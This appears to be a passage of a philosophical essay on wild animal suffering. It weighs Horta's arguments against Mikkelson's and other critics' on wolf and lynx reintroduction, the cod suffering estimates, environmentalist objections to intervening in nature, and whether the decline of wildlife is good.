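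The facts Mikkelson relies on are now in dispute. A trophic cascade occurs when a predator's effect on its prey passes to the plants that the prey eat. In 2025, William Ripple and colleagues reported a strong one in *The strength of the Yellowstone trophic cascade after wolf reintroduction*. They found that the average volume of willow crowns grew by about 1,500% between 2001 and 2020, to about 16 times its initial size. On the base-10 logarithmic scale they used to measure cascades, this increase gives a value of 1.21, which was higher than 82% of the values in a worldwide comparison.

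In *Flawed analysis invalidates claim of a strong Yellowstone trophic cascade* (2025), Daniel MacNulty and colleagues objected that Ripple's team had used a circular model, which estimated the willows' crown volume from their height, and had compared plots that did not match. According to SciTechDaily's *Did wolves really transform Yellowstone?*, Hobbs and colleagues, who collected the data during two decades of field experiments, had found only weak effects in 2024. MacNulty does not deny that predators matter in Yellowstone, but he thinks the willows' response was modest and varied from place to place with water, browsing and local conditions.

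A weak cascade undermines Mikkelson's reply, since a smaller recovery of willows leaves fewer gains to set against the elk's losses. It also weakens the conservationists' case for wolves, and it may mean that fear changed the elk's feeding less than Horta assumed, although the wolves certainly kill elk.

Even a strong cascade would not prove that the wolves benefited animals overall, because a rise in numbers is not automatically a gain for anyone. Many of the extra beavers would never have existed without the wolves, so counting their lives as a benefit requires the same controversial idea that Horta mentions when discussing future wolves. Without that idea, elk that were never born are not a loss either. And if most lives in the wild contain more suffering than happiness, as Horta believes, extra animals make things worse. Mikkelson's case is stronger for animals whose own lives improved,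 such as bison with more to eat, but measurements of willows cannot show whether those improvements outweigh what the elk suffered.

### Ducks, islands and lynx

Conservationists sometimes do the killing themselves, as they did on Santa Cruz. On some Californian islands, they killed plant-eating animals to save plant species. They also killed ruddy ducks, an example Horta cites, to stop them from breeding with the white-headed ducks of southern Europe.

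The duck case shows more clearly than the island fox case that protecting a species is different from protecting its members. Eagles were killing the foxes, but interbreeding does not obviously hurt any duck, and a hybrid can presumably live as well as its parents, so the only loss may be a distinct kind of duck. The comparison with humans is also starkest here, since hardly anyone would defend killing members of one human population to stop them from having children with another.

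In Scotland the debate has moved from wolves to lynx. Three charities have formed a partnership called Lynx to Scotland to explore reintroducing them. According to Trees for Life's *Lynx*, they would release up to 20 lynx over several years, in a region with enough woodland and prey for up to 250. In January 2026 they began a programme of 42 public sessions, with details going to 89,000 households. They would need a licence from NatureScot, the government's nature agency. It had not received an application when GB News published *Renewed calls to bring back extinct big cat as public consultation launches* that month. In the campaigners' own polling, public support was 61%.

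Scotland's First Minister, John Swinney, told a farmers' conference in February 2025 that his government would not reintroduce lynx or any other large carnivore. The month before, someone had illegally released four lynx in the Highlands, and one died after its capture, according to STV News' *Swinney rules out reintroduction of lynx or any large carnivores in Scotland*. Swinney said again on 6 February 2026 that his government had no such plans, according to Farmers Weekly's *Scots farmers demand action over species management costs*. He was still in office that September.

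An English project is further along. ShootingUK's *Kielder lynx reintroduction plan and deer* (2026) reports that 20 lynx could arrive in Northumberland from 2027, and that the project expects each lynx to kill about 50 deer. If that is a yearly rate, a Scottish population of 250 lynx would kill about 12,500 deer a year.

Much of the public argument is still about the human interests that Horta described in his wolf paper. The European Nature Trust's *Scottish communities in Highland and Moray gather to discuss lynx reintroduction* names attacks on sheep and their effect on farmers' livelihoods as a main concern, and mentions compensation as a remedy. Trees for Life lists help in managing deer numbers among the benefits of lynx, but doesn't discuss what the deer would suffer. To defend reintroduction on Horta's terms, supporters could try to show that lynx would replace stalkers and cause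 deer no more pain and fear than rifles do.

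## Suffering in the wild and how far environmentalists must oppose reducing it

Wolves, lynx and shooting cause only a small part of the suffering that concerns Horta. His third argument is about animals that die of hunger, cold, disease, parasites or predation soon after they hatch, including in places where people have never interfered. If he is right, most sentient animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness.

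### Why most animals die young

In *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes*, Horta (2010) argues that people believe wild animals live well because they think of unrepresentative examples. They picture adult tigers, whales and elephants, which have few predators, or adult gazelles, which may have some good years before a lion catches them. Most wild animals are much smaller than these, and most die before adulthood.

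If a population stays about the same size, each adult leaves on average one offspring that survives to replace it. A female bullfrog lays between 6,000 and 20,000 eggs. If she lays 10,000 in her life, two survive to replace her and a male, and the other 9,998 die before they can breed. Elephants lose far fewer of their young, but the great majority of animals are fish, amphibians and invertebrates, which lose nearly all of theirs.

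Horta explains the biology with a standard equation for population growth:

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*)

Here *N* is the number of animals, *t* is time, *r* is the rate at which they multiply when nothing holds them back, and *K* is the largest number their environment can support. When *N* is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the population grows almost unchecked. When *N* reaches *K*, the bracket is zero and growth stops, so each further birth is matched by a death. Biologists have also used *r* and *K* to name two ways of reproducing. "K-selected" species have few young and look after them, while "r-selected" species have huge numbers of young and give them little or no care. Horta admits that this is simplified, since many species mix the two.

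The equation covers only the number of animals. To draw a conclusion about suffering, Horta has to add that early deaths are usually painful and that an animal that dies within hours or days has little time to enjoy anything. He acknowledges that many of these animals may not be sentient and that a short life also leaves little time for suffering, but he thinks the numbers are large enough to overcome both doubts. Katz (2025), in *The Ethical Implications of Wild Animal Suffering for Conservation and Wildlife Management*, cites an estimate that wild mammals, birds and bony fishes outnumber people by more than a thousand to one, not counting insects.

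### The cod of the Gulf of Maine

Horta illustrates the argument with the Atlantic cod of the Gulf of Maine. The stock weighed about 33,700 tons in 2007. He assumes an average weight of 33.7 kilograms per fish, which he admits is too high, and so counts a million adults. He supposes that each lays 2 million eggs, that one egg in ten becomes a young fish, that each young fish has a one-in-ten chance of being sentient, and that it suffers for ten seconds before it dies. That gives 2 trillion × 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 200 billion seconds of suffering, or about 6,300 years, each time the cod breed.

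Mikkelson noticed that half the adults are male, which reduces the average to a million eggs per adult and the total to 100 billion seconds a year. His main objection is that Horta counted only the bad experiences. The 100 billion seconds come to 100,000 seconds, or just under 28 hours, for each of the million adults. If an adult cod's good experiences exceed its bad ones by that much in a year, they cancel the suffering of all the young. Mikkelson adds that a young cod probably enjoys more than ten seconds of life before something eats it, and that the meal gives the predator at least as much enjoyment.

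Mikkelson is right that Horta left out the good experiences, but his reply assumes that a second of ordinary contentment is enough to offset a second of dying. If dying is 100 times as intense, each adult needs 10 million good seconds a year, or about 116 days, to make up for it. If dying is more than about 316 times as intense, even enjoying every second of the year would not be enough. Nobody knows the right figure for cod, or whether a newly hatched fish can feel anything so intense.

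*Confutando la Visione Idilliaca della Natura* (Horta, 2020), an updated Italian version of the paper, treats the original estimates as too moderate. Horta now assumes that half the eggs hatch, that the young have a 90% chance of being sentient because they already have centralised nervous systems, and that each suffers for ten minutes. He also assumes that only the half a million females lay eggs. The total rises to 270 trillion seconds, or about 8.5 million years.

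| Estimate | Eggs | Hatching | Chance of sentience | Suffering each | Total | Net good time needed per adult, at equal intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horta, 2010 | 2 trillion | 10% | 10% | 10 seconds | 200 billion seconds | 2.3 days |
| Mikkelson's correction | 1 trillion | 10% | 10% | 10 seconds | 100 billion seconds | 1.2 days |
| Horta, 2020 | 1 trillion | 50% | 90% | 10 minutes | 270 trillion seconds | 8.6 years |

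On the new figures, the adults' enjoyment cannot make up for the suffering of the young, since each adult would need more than eight years' worth of enjoyment in every year it lives. Horta calculates that the young suffer 17.1 years for each mother, and concludes that suffering would still exceed enjoyment if an egg were 17 times less likely to produce a sentient animal. He again leaves out the males. At that level, the young would suffer about one year for each pair of adults, who live two years between them. His conclusion holds only if the chance is reduced by a factor of no more than about 8.5.

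A bigger problem is that the result depends heavily on guesses. Changing ten seconds to ten minutes multiplies the total by 60, and Horta gives no evidence for either figure. Raising the chance that young cod are sentient doesn't settle the matter either, because it makes their pleasures as well as their pains more likely. Horta concedes in his 2018 paper that a young fish may live for weeks or even months, long enough for some happiness to compensate for its suffering. Whether suffering outweighs happiness therefore depends largely on how an ordinary minute feels to a young fish, if it feels like anything.

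In 2023, the philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit raised a similar doubt about wild animals in general. In *What is life like as a wild animal?*, published in The Conversation, they object that a preoccupation with how animals die has distorted the picture of how they live. They expect wild lives to fall somewhere between paradise and constant misery, and think they are probably a lot better than many researchers suppose. Their argument is most persuasive for animals that live for years, such as adult deer. Death is a larger part of a life that lasts three days, although little is known about the rest of such a life.

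### If happiness outweighs suffering

Suppose ten thousand fish each suffer for a minute and die, and one survivor then has enough pleasure to outweigh all that suffering. A utilitarian must call this outcome good. Horta points out that egalitarians, and others who give priority to the worst off, can call it bad, because the survivor's pleasure did nothing for the fish that died. How bad they find it depends on how much priority they give the worst off.

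Horta also thinks people have reason to help a starving animal whether or not suffering outweighs happiness in nature as a whole. This makes his case for intervention stronger than the cod calculation alone would, but the overall balance still matters for some decisions. Preventing births helps only if the animals' lives would have been bad. A utilitarian who thought happiness outweighed suffering in nature would also have a reason to conserve it, even if some animals suffered as a result.

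### What ecocentrists and naturocentrists can accept

Environmentalists could agree with Horta about suffering in the wild and still oppose efforts to reduce it. His 2018 paper examines their views one by one.

Horta argues that ecocentrists can't object to intervention in nature as such, because they often intervene themselves to restore or conserve an ecosystem. They may regard hunger and early death as part of how an ecosystem works, but they have reason to oppose only changes that significantly transform an ecosystem they value. Most of them also care mainly about places that people have not altered too much. An immense number of wild animals live in cities, suburbs, industrial areas and intensively farmed fields, where ecocentrists have little to protect.

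Horta extends his double-standard argument to wild places. Ecocentrists who would damage an ecosystem to prevent enough human suffering should be willing to do the same for animals, and there may be enough animal suffering to outweigh the ecosystem's value.

This shows that an ecosystem's value cannot automatically settle the question. But the relevant comparison is between the suffering a particular intervention would remove and the value it would destroy, not between all the suffering in a forest and the value of the forest. An ecocentrist can admit that the suffering is enormous and still conclude that no intervention would remove enough of it to justify the value destroyed.

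Naturocentrists value what arose without human action, so their view gives them no reason to protect a forest that people planted. Horta concludes that they should allow people to help animals over an even wider area than ecocentrists should, although they will oppose such help more strongly in untouched places. He probably underestimates how much they would object elsewhere, because naturalness comes in degrees and a naturocentrist may want people to stop managing a planted forest so that it can gradually become wild again.

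### Biocentrism and Taylor's duty of non-interference

Horta expects more support from biocentrists, because they too care about individuals. Biocentrists who think suffering is bad have the same reasons to intervene as he does. Those who think only life and death matter still have reason to prevent early deaths, since most living things, including plants, die young. Horta argues that biocentrists need not object if successful intervention would leave fewer living things, because biocentrism is about what is good for living things and does not require there to be as many of them as possible. Similarly, someone who wants the best for humans can doubt that there should be more of them.

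That reply doesn't justify preventing births. If being alive is good in itself, a seedling that lives for a week has a week of something good. Its death may be bad because it could have lived longer, but that doesn't make its life worse than no life. A biocentrist of this kind has reason to prolong lives, and in a crowded habitat one organism's survival often leaves no room for another.

Paul Taylor, the best-known biocentrist, opposed intervention. His book *Respect for Nature* (1986) includes a duty of non-interference, which forbids people to restrict the freedom of wild organisms and requires them to leave ecosystems alone. He thought people should not take sides between a predator and its prey, since each has a good of its own.

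Horta says that biocentrists who reject intervention need a reason other than that living things count morally. Taylor's reason is that, although a starving fawn counts morally, respecting it means letting it live its own life. Horta can say that biocentrism alone does not forbid intervention, but he goes too far when he says that it requires people to support intervention. Biocentrism holds that an organism counts morally, which does not settle whether people should help it or leave it alone.

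Taylor's rule is hard to defend in the cases that matter most to Horta. Few people would leave a starving child alone out of respect for its freedom. Taylor could say that humans owe one another help as members of a society, whereas a wild creature's good lies in living by its own means. That may be true of an adult fox, but a larva that starves on its third day gains very little from its freedom. Taylor also thought that people should make amends for harming wild organisms, so he could accept a good deal of help in places they have damaged.

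### Deserts, elephants, whales and the climate

Horta finds few practical questions on which environmentalists and those who prioritise sentient individuals clearly agree. Some large environmental organisations support culls and have also lobbied for tests on animals to find out how chemicals affect the environment. His clearest example of agreement is opposition to planting and irrigating natural deserts. Ecocentrists and naturocentrists object to transforming a natural ecosystem, while Horta objects because more vegetation would feed more animals, most of which would die young.

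Protecting elephants may prevent suffering as well as benefit the elephants themselves, because they eat plants that would otherwise feed smaller animals with many more offspring. Whales also eat food that smaller animals could have eaten, but they may increase the number of animals because their faeces spread iron and other nutrients through the sea, which helps plankton grow. Horta warns that elephants may also have effects that nobody has considered.

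Climate change could harm many animals directly, especially those that can live only in certain conditions. But Horta thinks its overall effect on animal welfare depends mainly on whether it increases or reduces plant growth, and therefore the number of animals that hatch and soon die. He considers it unknown which of these will happen.

All these judgements depend on the claim that most small animals have bad lives. If Mikkelson is right that their lives are good on balance, concern for animals becomes a reason to green the desert, and the clearest case of agreement disappears.

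Horta applied the same reasoning to habitat protection when he spoke to Q and Jojo in 2025. If people let a population expand into land at the edge of its range, temperature and humidity there may be just good enough for the animals to breed one year and bad enough to kill them all the next. The larger habitat would then mean more animals with terrible lives, though Horta did not say that this always happens.

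### Whether anyone knows enough to intervene

In *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering*, Sandler and Palmer (2025) collect the main objections to managing ecosystems for animal welfare, without taking a side. One objection is that ecosystems are too complex. Where animals compete with and eat one another, a vaccine that helps one population may harm another. Delon and Purves (2018) argued in *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable* that people therefore have no reason to expect interventions to reduce suffering rather than increase it. Some advocates reply that whole systems have to change. Sandler and Palmer doubt that the result would still be a working ecosystem, and compare it to a large zoo that limits contact between species.

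Horta answered this kind of worry in 2010 with another charge of speciesism. Farming radically altered whole ecosystems, and few people object to it. If humans were dying, he says, nobody would call it too dangerous to alter an ecosystem to save them. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks people have no right to interfere in nature. It is a less convincing reply to those who worry about the danger, because people also worry about side effects when human lives are at stake, which is why they test medicines.

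In a 2023 paper, Horta and Dayron Teran defended more modest measures, such as vaccination, fertility control and help for animals caught in extreme weather. Horta had already pointed out that several countries vaccinate or feed wild animals, mainly for human benefit, so such programmes are feasible. It is harder to show that they reduce suffering overall. Faunalytics' *Should Humans Prevent Wild Animal Suffering?* gives the example of feeding deer through a hard winter, which leaves more deer competing for the same food the next year. Fertility control could prevent this by limiting population growth.

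*Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026) proposes a way to choose between such measures. It starts from the view that research for the distant future is not enough, because huge numbers of animals are suffering now. According to Faunalytics, the proposal is to estimate how much an intervention would probably improve welfare and then make two deductions. The first is for disturbing an ecosystem, since major disturbances tend to favour animals that breed fast and die young. The second is for irreversible losses, such as extinctions, because future generations might need those species to design ecosystems with less suffering.

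Low-risk measures with large benefits do best on this test. Examples include vaccinating animals against painful diseases and removing parasites whose ecological role other species could fill, such as skin-burrowing warble flies. People could start in cities and on farmland, where the effects are easier to predict, and try riskier measures on islands or in fenced reserves.

This is a good answer to the claim that uncertainty rules out every intervention, since a small trial that people can stop is very different from redesigning a forest. But the proposal lacks the data and field methods needed to intervene safely, and someone still has to decide how large each deduction should be. The complexity objection remains strong against large and irreversible projects.

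### Whether helping animals means dominating them

Some advocates hope to eventually alter predators genetically so they no longer hunt, or to reduce brood sizes in species that have many offspring. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has called for "the gradual supplanting of the natural by the just". Sandler and Palmer report that critics find such plans paternalistic or even colonial, because a small and probably affluent group would decide what is best for everyone else. The critics also think the plans would extend the human control over nature that helped cause the ecological crisis.

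A related objection is that wild animals belong to sovereign communities that outsiders have no right to reorganise. Horta told Q and Jojo that many animals form no such communities and deserve the same respect as those that do. Even where a community exists, its sovereignty would not normally be a reason to refuse food to its starving members.

Vaccinating a fox is no more an act of domination than vaccinating a baby, who cannot consent either. Permanent control over how every animal breeds and eats would be very different, even if the people in charge meant well. The objection that intervention is domination therefore mostly doesn't apply to the modest measures that Horta and Teran defend, but it does apply to the more ambitious plans.

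### Whether the decline of wildlife is good

If most wild animals have bad lives and people can do little to improve them, it seems best for there to be fewer wild animals. Sandler and Palmer note that the huge losses of wild vertebrates over the past 50 years would then look like a good thing. Mikkelson cites an average fall of 58% between 1970 and 2012 in the vertebrate populations that researchers tracked. Most people regard this as a disaster, and critics conclude that a theory that implies it is good must be wrong.

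The 2026 proposal gives part of an answer. Habitat destruction may replace long-lived animals with larger numbers of short-lived ones, so suffering could increase even as vertebrate numbers fall. Extinctions also remove species that people might later need. Horta can add that losing a home or starving is bad for the animals affected, and that nobody should harm them just because fewer animals will live there afterwards.

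These are good reasons to oppose much of the destruction, but they do not explain why a world with less wildlife would be worse. Horta opposes greening a desert because more animals would come into existence to suffer and die. The same reasoning supports letting a forest turn into a desert. Giving priority to the worst off doesn't avoid this conclusion, since fewer animals would have terrible lives if the forest became a desert.

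To answer the objection, Horta must either accept this conclusion or give up the claim that suffering prevails in nature, while keeping the duty to help animals in need. If he keeps that claim and a forest dried out without much suffering, leaving fewer short-lived animals, he would have to call the change an improvement, unless people might one day have made the forest a better place for animals to live.
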